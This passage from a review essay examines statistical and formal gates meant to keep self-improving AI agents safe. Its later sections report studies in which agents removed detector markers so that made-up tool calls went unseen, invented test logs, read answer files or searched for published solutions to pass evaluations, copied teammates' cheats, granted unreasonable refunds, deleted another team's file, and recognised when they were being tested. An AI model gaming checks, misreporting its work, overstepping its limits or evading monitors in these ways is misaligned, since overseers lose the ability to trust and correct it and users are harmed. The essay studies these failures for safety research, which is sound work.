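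One of their theorems shows that if every attempt uses at most a fixed number of pass-or-fail comparisons, and the levels αₖ add up to a finite budget, then the expected number of acceptances over an endless run is finite, even if the system never runs out of better candidates. This is because a good candidate's chance of passing is at most a fixed multiple of αₖ, so these chances also have a finite sum. The multiple is astronomically large for 512 comparisons, so the theorem does not predict when a real system would stop accepting candidates. A gate may avoid the limit by collecting more evidence at later attempts, as in the table of sample sizes.

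### Betting against "no improvement"

Designers who want to stop a test as soon as the result is clear can use e-values. Doing this with an ordinary test is a mistake, because each extra check is another opportunity for a good-looking result to occur by chance. An e-value measures evidence as the winnings from a bet against the null hypothesis, on terms that make the bet fair or unfavourable if the null is true.

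PACE uses the simplest version. The candidate and the incumbent attempt the same problems, and the gate ignores every problem that both get right or both get wrong. On the rest, a candidate that is no better than the incumbent should win at most half the time. The gate starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets half its current wealth on the candidate each time:

- If only the candidate is right, wealth is multiplied by 1.5.
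- If only the incumbent is right, wealth is multiplied by 0.5.

With even odds, the average of the two multipliers is 1, so wealth does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, a player in such a game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting stake. The gate accepts the candidate once wealth reaches 20, which limits the chance of a false acceptance to 5% however often it checks. Eight straight wins are enough, since they bring wealth to 1.5⁸, or 25.6, and so are 13 wins and 3 losses, which bring it to 24.3.

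ZayxShawn tried PACE in the experiments where greedy acceptance had done badly. PACE accepted fewer than one change per run and left accuracy at or very near its starting level. In other runs, the initial prompt contained a harmful instruction, and removing it could improve the agent a great deal. PACE accepted the removal and nothing else, while 30% to 42% of the changes the greedy gate accepted were not improvements. With the largest model, PACE gained 74 points with a standard deviation of 4 across runs, and the greedy gate gained 54 with a standard deviation of 30. PACE also used about 18% fewer problem evaluations because it could stop early. A paired test with a fixed number of problems did about as well when the gain was this large.

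PACE limits the chance of a false acceptance for each proposed change, but not across the whole run. If an agent proposes 100 useless changes, a 5% limit on each still allows five false acceptances on average. The guarantee also requires fair odds on every problem when the candidate is no better, and reusing the same 40 problems can make those odds unfair. ZayxShawn treats the effect of reuse as a question for experiments, not one the theorem covers.

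Small gains are hard for PACE to detect. When PACE bets half its wealth each time, that wealth tends to grow only if the candidate wins more than about 63% of the problems on which it and the current version differ. If they differ on only eight of the 40 problems, the candidate has to win all eight to pass.

### Limiting the share of bad acceptances

TRUST, published in November 2026, limits errors across the whole run but allows more of them than the Statistical Gödel Machine. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, define a "false evolution rate":

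FER = E[F / max(R, 1)]

R is the number of changes the gate accepts during the run, F is the number of those that are unacceptable, and E is the average over possible runs. In the main experiments, a change is unacceptable if it lowers the true score by at least 10 points, and the gate has to keep FER at or below 30%. A run with ten accepted changes could therefore include three unacceptable ones.

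Limiting a share lets the gate loosen its threshold as it accepts more changes. With 30 rounds and a budget of 0.30, an equal division gives each round 0.01. The test level is that amount multiplied by one more than the number of changes accepted so far. At first, the evidence has to reach 100 times the starting stake, but after four acceptances, 20 times is enough. TRUST also has a language model read each proposal and the history of the run, and assign more of the budget to promising candidates. The guarantee holds even if the model judges badly, because the gate fixes the level before the test begins and never assigns more than the total budget.

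TRUST also corrects for reused test data. It calculates the chance that each task was used in an earlier round and raises the required score in proportion. The standard setting allows for reused tasks inflating a bad candidate's score by up to 2 points. The guarantee depends on that allowance being large enough, and Gao and colleagues have no method for finding the right value. In one test setting, 23% of the changes accepted without the correction were not improvements. A correction three times the standard size reduced that to zero, but the standard correction gave the highest final gain.

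The main experiment used three benchmarks: HotpotQA (questions that require several documents), DROP (reading combined with arithmetic), and APPS (programming problems). Agents built on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash edited their own harnesses for 30 rounds, and the researchers repeated each combination of benchmark and model with five random seeds. Each benchmark had 200 validation examples for the gates and 300 separate examples for measuring true performance. The table gives averages over the six combinations. It counts every accepted change that failed to improve the score, a stricter standard than the 10-point tolerance in the guarantee.

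| Gate | Final gain | Accepted changes that did not help | Improving candidates accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.6 points | 45.59% | 51% |
| PACE | 22.4 points | 1.1% | 8% |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Hoeffding test | 2.8 points | 0% | 0.6% |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Bernstein test | 0 points | 0% | 0% |
| TRUST | 24.8 points | 2.78% | 14% |

The strictest gates accepted almost no changes. The Hoeffding version accepted three in all its runs combined, and the Bernstein version accepted none. This is probably because they require such large improvements. By the sample-size formula, a Hoeffding gate with 200 paired tests and a level of 0.025 accepts only candidates that score at least 19 points higher than the incumbent.

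TRUST made far fewer errors than the greedy gate but finished only 1.2 points ahead on average. Given the reported standard errors, chance could account for that difference, and the greedy gate finished ahead in two of the six combinations. The greedy gate accepted so many good changes that they largely made up for the bad ones. TRUST had a clearer advantage in stability, with the average run's largest fall from an earlier peak being 0.05 points, compared with 5 points for the greedy gate. TRUST's 2.4-point lead over PACE is less likely to be luck, although PACE accepted a slightly smaller share of changes that did not help.

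### Small losses that add up

The guarantee behind TRUST is much weaker than these results. It does not count a change that lowers the score by 9 points as an error. Suppose an agent starts at 80% and accepts five changes that each lower its score by 6 points. It ends at 50% with a false evolution rate of zero. A larger test set would not prevent this, because a 6-point drop is within the tolerance and more evidence of that makes the gate more likely to accept the change.

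Gao and colleagues include the tolerance because it makes good candidates much easier to accept. Showing that a candidate is less than 10 points worse takes less evidence than showing that it is better, and their proof that the gate will eventually accept nearly all improving candidates requires some tolerance. The runs lost very little in practice, but a proposer that offered mostly slightly worse candidates could lose more without violating the guarantee.

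Medical regulators face the same problem, known as bio-creep. Jean Feng, Scott Emerson and Noah Simon studied it in 2021 for medical software whose developers keep updating a machine learning model. If a regulator approves each update that is not much worse than an approved version, the small declines can add up to a large one. As Wu and colleagues describe the study, its approval policies compare updates with previously approved models, and one policy limits the chance of any bad approval over an unlimited period. Feng, Emerson and Simon also found that a policy becomes less able to approve good updates as it uses up its error budget, which is the same difficulty the Statistical Gödel Machine has at later attempts.

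Designers could limit the drift in a self-improving agent by comparing every candidate with a fixed reference version as well as with the incumbent. If no version may score more than 10 points below the original, the agent that started at 80% cannot fall below 70%, except through a testing error. The designers would have to keep the reference version and run extra tests against it. They would also need to replace it with a better version occasionally, because otherwise the agent could lose everything it had gained since the start.

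### Getting more from each test

*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates what a change gains on tasks the agent used to fail from what it loses on tasks the agent used to solve. Suppose an agent fails 30% of the time. A change adds 5 points to its overall score by fixing some of those failures, and shifts its results on the other 70% by at most 4 points on average. The overall gain is then at least 5 − 0.7 × 4 = 2.2 points. Because this rule counts every shift on the solved tasks as a possible loss, it cannot approve small gains once the score is high. Measuring the actual losses removes that limit, but the minimum number of test runs in the worst case is inversely proportional to the distance from a perfect score, so it is ten times higher at 99% than at 90%.

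Cai and colleagues also found that a gate had rejected good candidates. They generated 288 changes to a data-science agent and tested them on separate tasks that the gate had not used. Between 26% and 39% met the target for improvement, depending on how the agent produced them. The gate, which had 48 tasks, approved two. Further testing of one rejected candidate supported a real gain of at least 5.6 points on the separate tasks. If a gated system stops improving, its designers may therefore need more test data rather than better proposals.

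An accepted change can also alter the conditions the agent works under, for example by changing which data it collects. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) extends the Statistical Gödel Machine's gate to allow for this. The extended gate subtracts a penalty from the measured gain, based on how far the candidate's scores differ from the incumbent's, and keeps the incumbent if the evidence is insufficient. Real improvements also change the scores, so the penalty always removes part of a real gain. Sengupta does not prove that the combined system is safe, and left the gate out of the live coding experiments because it took too long to run.

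*Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, November 2026) introduced BranchCert, the most direct attempt to reduce the amount of testing. BranchCert tests a batch of candidates against one incumbent. All of them work through the tasks in the same random order, so the incumbent attempts each task only once. Testing stops when the evidence either supports one candidate or rules out the whole batch. BranchCert also uses results from earlier rounds to predict new ones, and bets only on the difference between the predicted and actual results. Bad predictions mean more testing but do not weaken the guarantee.

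In the main experiment, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model revised its own prompt. Each round compared eight candidate prompts with the current one on 3,000 tasks, which would take 27,000 runs in full. To qualify, a candidate had to gain at least 2 points on mathematics and lose no more than 2 on general knowledge. BranchCert reached a decision after 19.4% of the runs on average, or about 5,200, and made no errors in 384 replays of the recorded rounds. No candidate qualified in 41 of the 48 rounds. Gates that used only 3, 10 or 30 mathematics tasks and a small check on general knowledge accepted a candidate that did not qualify in 58% to 79% of replays.

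BranchCert ran fewer tests per round, so it completed 12 rounds with the amount of testing needed for four full ones. It reached 92.4% on separate mathematics tasks, while a system that ran every test completed four rounds and reached 86.5%. The system that used three-task comparisons accepted 22 changes over three runs, 18 of which fell short, and finished slightly below its starting score.

BranchCert needs fewer tests partly because its guarantee covers less. It applies only to the results recorded on a fixed set of tasks, where running every test would give the exact answer. It does not cover performance on new tasks, or even a second run on the same ones. When Wang and colleagues repeated a round with settings meant to make the model's output predictable, about 6% of the individual results changed. In a separate test on 500 new mathematics problems, the final prompts from the six runs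 gained 4.9 points on average, but nearly half of the total gain came from one run that gained 13.8 points.

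## Whether a safety gate can bound risk without stopping growth

A safety gate that is almost always right can still fail over a long run. Suppose the gate has a 1% chance of accepting a dangerous change in each generation, independently of the others. The chance of getting through 100 generations without accepting one is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of accepting at least one is about 63%. After 500 generations, it is over 99%.

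If failures tend to happen together, for example because they share one blind spot, the total can be lower. By the union bound, it can never exceed the sum of the separate chances. Designers can therefore limit the risk of an endless run by making the chance fall from one generation to the next, but it has to fall fast enough for the sum to stay finite:

| Chance at generation n | Total risk after 100 generations | After a million | Over an endless run |
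|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | Almost 100% | 100% |
| 1% / n | 5% | 13% | 100% |
| 1% / n² | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |

This arithmetic treats each change as either dangerous or harmless, but misalignment can also build up gradually, like the small performance losses that TRUST tolerates. *SAHOO* (2026), which describes a monitoring framework for self-improving systems, warns that this can happen even when no single cycle breaks a rule.

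### Two conditions for safe growth

Because a gate could stay safe by rejecting everything, Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, sets two conditions. Let δₙ be the chance that the gate accepts an unsafe candidate at generation n, and let TPRₙ be the chance that it accepts a safe one. The conditions are:

δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + … < ∞

TPR₁ + TPR₂ + TPR₃ + … = ∞

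The first condition keeps the total risk bounded. The second means that if every candidate were safe, the gate would never stop accepting them. This condition applies to all safe changes, whether or not they improve performance.

Both rates describe the gate alone. If 10% of candidates are unsafe and the gate lets through 10% of those, the risk per generation is 1%. A proposer that produced fewer unsafe candidates would lower the risk without any change to the gate.

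Scrivens argues that no classifier can meet both conditions. A classifier here is a gate that accepts or rejects a candidate based on some of its measured features. The main assumption is overlap, meaning that any features found among safe candidates also occur among unsafe ones.

### Why the two rates fall together

The proof compares how common a set of features x is in the two groups:

L(x) = frequency of x among safe candidates / frequency of x among unsafe candidates

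If L is never more than 20, safe candidates pass at most 20 times as often as unsafe ones, whatever rule the gate uses to accept candidates, so TPR ≤ 20δ. If the δs add up to 1 over the whole run, the TPRs add up to at most 20. Wu and colleagues' limit on how many changes their statistical gate can accept works in the same way.

Often L has no maximum, because a few safe candidates have features that are extremely rare among unsafe ones. Scrivens uses Hölder's inequality to limit how much these few can add:

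TPRₙ ≤ C × δₙ^β

The exponent β is between 0 and 1, and C depends on how different the two groups are. If the features follow two bell curves whose averages are one standard deviation apart, β = 2/3 and C = 2.72 are valid choices. A false acceptance rate of 1% then allows a true positive rate of at most 13%, and a false acceptance rate of one in a million allows at most 0.027%.

The rest of the proof adds up these limits:

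1. Suppose δₙ is at most c/nᵖ, with p greater than 1, so that the total risk is finite.
2. TPRₙ is then at most a constant divided by n^(pβ).
3. Those limits have a finite sum if pβ is greater than 1. With p = 2 and β = 2/3, for example, pβ is 4/3. For a smaller p, a β closer to 1 works, at the cost of a larger C.
4. The true positive rates therefore have a finite sum too, which violates the second condition.

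The proof's first step excludes some schedules that have a finite sum, such as 1/(n ln² n), because they fall too slowly. Scrivens concedes that with such a schedule the best possible classifier may satisfy both conditions. With overlapping bell curves it does, because its true positive rate falls a little more slowly than δ. Bounded risk and endless growth are therefore compatible in principle even for a classifier, and the practical question is how slow the growth would be.

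### What a risk budget allows

For bell curves, Scrivens calculates the most that any classifier could accept:

U = N × Φ(Φ⁻¹(B/N) + Δ)

N is the number of generations, B is the sum of the δs, and Δ is the distance between the averages of the safe and unsafe groups, in standard deviations. Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z.

With a million generations, a budget of 1 and a separation of 1.0, spreading the budget evenly is best, so each generation may accept an unsafe candidate one time in a million. The threshold must be 4.75 standard deviations above the unsafe average, which is 3.75 above the safe average. Only about 87 in a million safe candidates score that high, so the gate accepts at most about 87 safe changes in the whole run.

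A budget of 1 allows a lot of risk. If every candidate were unsafe, the chance of accepting at least one would be 63%, as in the opening example. With a budget of 0.01, the maximum falls from 87 to about 2.

Scrivens also reports separations of 0.059 to 0.091, measured on three simulated robots. The formula gives very different results depending on the separation:

| Separation | Most safe changes accepted in a million generations, with a budget of 1 |
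|---|---|
| 0.059 | 1.3 |
| 0.091 | 1.6 |
| 1.0 | 87 |
| 2.0 | 2,900 |
| 3.0 | 40,000 |
| 5.0 | 600,000 |

Accepting candidates at random would let through one safe change for each unit of budget, and at the measured separations the best classifier is barely better. But these measurements are of little use for judging gates for advanced AI. They come from a companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), in which the candidates were random changes to the weights of small networks. For these robots, "unsafe" meant that the reward fell below a threshold.

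The companion paper also tested 18 classifiers on a 240-weight network that steers a simulated robot around obstacles. One, trained only at the start, accepted 42% of safe candidates but also 37% of unsafe ones. Another, which Scrivens retrained during the run, rejected everything after step 42. These results show how poorly these classifiers worked, but they don't test the theorem much, since any gate with a constant false acceptance rate violates the first condition.

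A gate can increase the separation by running more tests. If one test separates safe from unsafe candidates by 0.1 standard deviations, the average of 2,500 independent tests separates them by 5 standard deviations. To accept half of all safe candidates, the gate needs about 2,260 such tests when δ is one in a million and about 3,150 when δ is one in 100 million, so making δ 100 times smaller takes only about 40% more tests. Bounded risk therefore looks much easier to achieve than the figure of 87 suggests, provided that the tests are independent and respond to the danger. If no test triggers a dangerous behaviour, the separation stays at zero however many tests the gate runs.

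Scrivens's own experiments fit this view. A gate that ran full simulations of each candidate accepted 78 safe changes and no unsafe ones in 200 steps. Such a gate requires the heavy computation that a classifier is meant to avoid.

The main theorem also assumes that the safe and unsafe groups look the same in every generation, which is doubtful when the system keeps changing how it proposes candidates. It might learn to propose safer changes, or unsafe ones that are harder to detect. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that guarantees established for one version of the improvement mechanism must be checked again after that mechanism is revised. Scrivens extends the theorem to changing groups, but only if the difference between them stays below a fixed limit and the risk falls faster.

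Scrivens also restricts the theorem to continuous changes, such as small adjustments to weights. Edits to code are discrete, so the theorem does not formally cover coding agents that rewrite their own harnesses. Some of these agents' edits, such as correcting a comment, may be recognisably safe.

### Accepting only changes in a proven safe region

Scrivens's proposed escape is a gate that accepts a change only if a proof shows it to be safe. It starts from a network with weights θ₀ that has passed a full check with some margin m to spare. For a robot, m could be the smallest distance it keeps from any obstacle. The gate also needs a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how much the behaviour can change for each unit of change in the weights. It accepts new weights θ only if

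‖θ − θ₀‖ < m / L

The left side is the distance between the old and new weights. A change within the limit cannot use up the margin, so the robot still avoids the obstacles. In the 240-weight example, m was 0.326 and L was 44.57, so the safe region was a ball of radius 0.0073. The guarantee covers only the starting points and targets used in the original check.

The theorem does not apply to the ball verifier because no unsafe candidate lies inside the ball, so the overlap assumption is false there. Scrivens presents this as a difference in kind between verification and classification, but the verifier also decides by measuring a feature of the candidate, its distance from θ₀. A classifier that accepted the same ball would do exactly as well. The verifier's advantage is a proof of where the safe region lies, and its usefulness depends on how large a region anyone can prove safe.

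So far these regions are small. For one family of robot controllers, the provable radius fell from 0.009 for a controller with 84 weights to 0.00003 for one with 17,408.

Scrivens estimates that a verifier could accept 500,000 changes in a million generations, compared with 87 for a classifier. The verifier's figure assumes that half of all candidates land inside the ball, which requires very small changes. In the 240-weight example, a typical random change of the original size moved the weights by about 0.155, roughly 21 times the ball's radius, and the ball verifier accepted no changes of that size. The estimate therefore compares a classifier checking large changes with a verifier checking tiny ones.

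Accepting 500,000 versions does not amount to growth if they all lie in the same ball. When Scrivens let the robot's controller improve as far as it could within one ball, the controller gained 3% in performance and used 95% of the radius.

To go further, the system can run the full check on its best version and draw a new ball around it. Chaining ten balls this way improved the controller by about 10%, but in the run reported in detail the margin fell from 0.36 to 0.05. In a test with a robot arm and obstacles, the margin fell from 0.046 to 0.001, and the final balls allowed hardly any movement. One of the five arm runs also accepted six unsafe versions in 400 checks, which a correct value of L would have prevented. Without obstacles, the margin grew as the arm's performance improved. Chaining seems to work well when better performance also makes the system safer, and to stall when the best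 performance lies close to the safety limit.

Scrivens also tried the verifier on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, while training 147,456 added weights. A version counted as safe if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice the value after fine-tuning. All 50 versions sampled inside the ball met this standard, and the true positive rate was 35%. Fifty successes in 50 samples are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%.

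L was estimated from random samples and multiplied by five for caution. Dividing the margin by L gives a radius of about 97, but the experiment used 2.53 because Scrivens capped the radius at half the size of the weight vector. The result shows that modest changes to GPT-2 did not ruin its predictions. It is weak evidence that the calculated bound works, and perplexity is only distantly related to danger.

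A larger test used Qwen2.5-7B, with 7.6 billion weights, and a full check of 10 adversarial prompts. The ball verifier accepted 79% of 200 training steps without a full check, and the 42 full checks found no problem. In a second run, with 50 prompts in the full check, 20 of 49 full checks failed, and the final model did not pass. This kind of verifier preserves only what its starting check measured, so its guarantee is weak if that check is not thorough.

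Elmecker-Plakolm and Fasterling (2025) independently developed the idea of a safe region in *Provably Safe Model Updates*. They compute the largest connected region of weights that they can certify against a specification. If an update falls outside the region, they move it to a point inside instead of rejecting it. This may preserve part of a useful change that the ball verifier would reject.

### Rice's theorem and the option to refuse

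A gate with no false acceptances may seem to conflict with Rice's theorem (1953). The theorem states that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

No safety checker can be right about every program. Suppose a program first runs some other program and then does something unsafe. It is unsafe exactly when the other program finishes, so a perfect safety checker could determine whether any program ever finishes, which Alan Turing proved is impossible.

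A widely reported 2021 paper by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used this argument to conclude that nobody can guarantee that a superintelligent system will stay contained. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, replied that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, while engineers study particular ones. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but particular statements, such as Pythagoras's theorem, can still be proved. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) similarly recommends building systems with guarantees from the start.

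*On Controllability of AI* (2020) objects that most developers will not do this, and estimates about a 91% chance of having to deal with an "arbitrary" AI. That number is based on a rough guess about how many researchers work on safety, so it deserves little weight. The objection is stronger for recursive self-improvement, because the system writes its own candidates and people do not control their form.

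Even so, a gate doesn't have to judge every program, because it may reject any it cannot verify. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) defines some programs that the gate must accept and others that it must reject, and allows it to reject any other safe program. The eBPF verifier, which checks small programs before they run in an operating system's kernel, already works this way.

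Never accepting an unsafe program lowers the gate's true positive rate, as it did with the candidate that Moser and colleagues built to run the gate on itself. Pérez-Acle's version performs a forbidden action only if the gate certifies it as safe. Accepting this program would make it unsafe, so the gate must reject it. The program then never does anything unsafe, which means the gate has rejected a safe program. The program is only slightly longer than the gate's own code.

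Such cases seem to be rare among ordinary programs. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, and running each for 128 steps exposed every unsafe one among those the study could classify. But a self-improving system's candidates are not random, and a system under pressure to pass the gate might produce more such cases.

A time limit makes the question decidable, since the gate can run each candidate until the limit. But Pérez-Acle proves that for some programs, a checker that is always right must take about as long as running the program. A faster checker must sometimes give a wrong answer or no answer.

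Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, applies Rice's theorem to self-modification to show that no algorithm can decide, for every system, whether a safety property will survive the next change. The paper's conclusion, that lasting certification is possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped evolving, is too strong. The theorem rules out a gate that gives the right answer for every change, but a gate can still certify some changes and refuse the rest, and the certified changes may alter what the system does. Amin's interpreter, for example, gains new behaviour with each proof that its gate accepts.

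Rice's theorem allows a gate with zero false acceptances. Growth under such a gate depends on how many worthwhile improvements come in a form the gate can verify, and the theorem does not determine that number.

### A validation margin and a capacity cap

A gate can also bound the risk of a whole run by restricting what the system may become. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, propose a rule with two gates:

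- *Validation.* The candidate's error on separate validation data must be lower than the incumbent's by at least 2ε + τ. The allowance ε covers sampling error, and τ is the smallest real gain worth accepting.
- *Capacity.* The candidate must belong to a family of predictors, fixed in advance, whose capacity is at most K. Capacity here is the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way.

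The second gate is necessary because a system can improve its score by becoming more flexible. A curve with enough bends can pass through any set of points, even random ones, and still predict new points badly. If each accepted change may add another bend, the system can eventually fit any validation set. Wang and colleagues prove that learning from limited data remains reliable for every possible data source only if the capacity of every model the system can reach stays below a fixed limit.

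With both gates in place, there is a high probability that every accepted change reduces the true error by at least τ. That probability does not shrink as the number of changes grows, even if the gate reuses the same validation data, because ε covers the whole family at once. The price is a large ε, roughly

ε ≈ √((K + ln(1/δ)) / n)

where n is the number of validation examples and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The exact formula includes a constant, taken here as 1. With K = 100, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 examples, ε is about 10 percentage points, so a candidate must cut the error by more than 20 points to pass. Suppose instead that a coding agent may edit 1,000 bytes of its harness. That limits K to 8,000, and reducing ε to one point would take about 80 million examples.

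The rule also limits growth directly. If the initial error is 30%, the lowest error in the family is 10% and τ is 2 points, the gate can accept at most (30 − 10) / 2 = 10 changes. To continue after that, the designers would have to allow a larger family and gather more data to match.

"Error" in this theorem means the average loss on a fixed source of data, so the rule works as a safety gate only if that loss measures harm. The average can also be low even when a rare disaster is possible. Wang and colleagues add that the guarantee requires a protected verifier, or at least a gate that changes only in ways that preserve the capacity limit.

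## The argument that a chain of checked steps stays safe

The main safety argument for gating resembles a mathematical induction, a proof that covers an endless sequence by establishing the first case and showing that each case carries over to the next. Let s₀ be the first version of a system, sₙ the version in use after n accepted changes, and A(s) the statement that version s is acceptable. The argument is:

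1. A(s₀) is true, because people examined the first version before starting the process.
2. If A(sₙ) is true and the gate accepts sₙ₊₁, then A(sₙ₊₁) is true, because the gate admits only successors at least as acceptable as the incumbent.
3. Therefore A(sₙ) is true for every n.

The argument requires people to trust only one kind of comparison, between each version and the one before it, so they don't have to predict what version 1,000 will do. The logic is valid, so the conclusion is in doubt only if a premise is. The premise about the test has to hold at every generation, because even a small chance of error adds up over a long run, and a test that tolerates slight losses in safety lets safety decline gradually.

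The premise that the starting version is safe can also be false, and even a perfect gate can let that version's faults pass to its successors. One experiment in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) began with a coding system that refused only 36.3% of requests for malicious code. If a gate had required each successor to be at least that safe, version 1,000 could still have refused only 36.3%.

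### Why checked steps look safer than unchecked ones

Small changes are easier to check. If an agent edits 50 lines of its harness, a reviewer can read all of them, and most of what people have learned about the current version still applies to the new one. When something goes wrong, the fault is probably in the edit or in how it interacts with older code. But a short edit can still have a large effect, for example if it deletes the one line that checks permissions.

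A record of every change helps people find faults that the gate missed. Zhang and colleagues kept the code changes and test results for every agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive, so they could find where a behaviour began and go back to an earlier version. Going back restores the code, but it doesn't recover a customer's deleted files or undo a data leak. The researchers also ran the agents in sandboxes with time limits and restricted network access, which limits the harm a bad version can do before anyone notices it.

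Developers will keep changing their systems with or without gates, so it is fair to compare gated change with ungated change. Shao and colleagues studied agents that updated their own weights, memory, tools or workflow without any safety check, and called the resulting harm "misevolution". In one test, Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion weights set themselves coding problems and trained on their own attempts for 200 steps. The researchers tested them with harmful requests every 10 steps. The share of safe responses tended to fall as training went on, even when the self-generated training data contained nothing openly harmful.

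Saved memories alone made another agent much less safe, with no change to its weights. The agent, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, spent three rounds working on SWE-bench problems and writing down strategies. With those notes in its context, it refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4% without them. It produced harmful code for 20.6% of requests, up from 0.6%.

A simulated customer service agent's behaviour was stable until some time between rounds 50 and 60, when it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. The agent then associated refunds with good ratings, and its safety score collapsed.

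A gate that repeated these safety tests after each round would probably have caught the two memory failures, and rollback would have removed the notes that caused them. The slow decline during self-training is harder to catch, because the drop over any 10 steps may be too small to distinguish from noise. Comparing each version with the original model would help.

Later repairs only partly worked. Extra safety training raised one self-trained model's share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training. Telling the coding agent to treat its notes as reference material rather than rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%. Rejecting a harmful change before anything builds on it therefore seems better than correcting the system later.

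### Whether the gate measures what people want

A performance gate can approve a change that makes a system less safe. One system used AFlow, a program that searches for better ways to organise an agent's work. Over 20 rounds of selection on coding problems, its refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the share of requests that produced malicious code rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

The winning workflow looked harmless, and a person who reviewed the change would probably have approved it. It made three separate attempts at each task, and a final step picked the best one. That step favoured detailed, complete answers, which is sensible for ordinary programming. But when the request was for malware, it chose code that really contacted an attacker's server over code that only printed a message saying it had.

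Designers can respond by adding a safety test to the gate, but the system may then learn to defeat that test. Zhang and colleagues saw this in a side experiment on made-up tool use. The model in their agents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes wrote a command and its result as plain text without running anything. Sakana AI describes a case in which the model invented a log of passing unit tests. The log stayed in the model's context, so the model later treated its code as tested.

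The researchers ran the Darwin Gödel Machine for 150 iterations to see whether it could fix the problem. The agent's code added markers to the log whenever a tool really ran. If those markers turned up in the model's own text, the model had imitated a tool call. Each new agent attempted three programming tasks. On each task, it could earn up to one point for avoiding imitation and, if it did, up to one more for using tools in every call to the model.

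One agent reached the perfect average of 2.0 after two modifications. It had removed the markers from the log, despite instructions not to change them, so the detector would find nothing even if the model was still inventing results. Another agent scored 1.67 without cheating. Its lineage had improved the record of tool use and tried methods such as deleting claims about tools that had never run. A gate that accepted the highest score would have chosen the agent that cheated.

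Zhang and colleagues had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and they report that cheating was more frequent when they left it visible. The record of changes also worked as intended and let them see quickly what the top scorer had done. But someone had to read the edit, because the score didn't distinguish this agent from one that had solved the problem.

### How often agents cheat

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety tests launched in December 2026, measures how often an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a rate of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Cheating here includes more than tampering with a score. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared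 cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using.

The choice of model therefore matters a lot to a gated system, but even an agent that tried to cheat in 0.8% of generations, independently each time, would have about a 55% chance of trying at least once in 100 generations. The gate would catch some of these attempts. The tracker's scenarios are not self-improvement tasks, so the real rate could be much higher or lower.

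Cheating can also distort the scores a gate relies on. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited every run. Without any instruction about cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% legitimately. Some searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the answers from the test system's files. A gate that counted passes would have overestimated some models' ability by up to fivefold.

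Explicit warnings against cheating reduced it from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more under at least one of the warnings. The remaining cheating also shifted from web searches toward probing the test system, which is worse in an agent that has to pass a test.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), similarly reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, with 475 runs per model, GPT-5.4 cheated 14.1% of the time and Claude 4.7 Opus 9.1%, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Most models would not admit it afterwards, so asking a candidate whether it cheated is a poor substitute for reading its logs.

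A gate can be set to count only the tasks that an audit confirms the candidate solved properly. This is an improvement, and Kouremetis's audit shows it is feasible for a study with 1,518 runs. But the auditing work grows with every generation, and the auditor has to recognise each new form of cheating.

### Cheats that outlast their rejection

The inductive argument assumes that a rejected candidate has no effect on later generations. In a system that keeps logs or an archive, later agents may read about the candidate and copy it.

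*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents worked in teams and could see a shared record of one another's submissions. When Vaid told them that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

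Vaid then changed only the label on the cheat. Most agents copied it even when it was labelled "rejected", and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had turned the cheat down. The effect also carried over to new work. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again when given a different problem and an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record.

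These agents were teammates working on shared problems rather than successive versions of one system, but an agent that reads its ancestors' logs is in much the same position. The Mendel Gödel Machine shows agents the records of other branches, and other systems let agents study failed versions. Designers could keep a full record for people and remove known cheats from the copy that agents read. This would not protect later generations from cheats that nobody had identified, and a filter that was too broad would also remove failures worth learning from.

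### Whether behaviour in a test predicts later behaviour

A candidate may behave well in testing and badly in use, because real work differs from the test or because the model recognises the test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a recent model, when given an alignment test, usually considered whether it was being tested. It also reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

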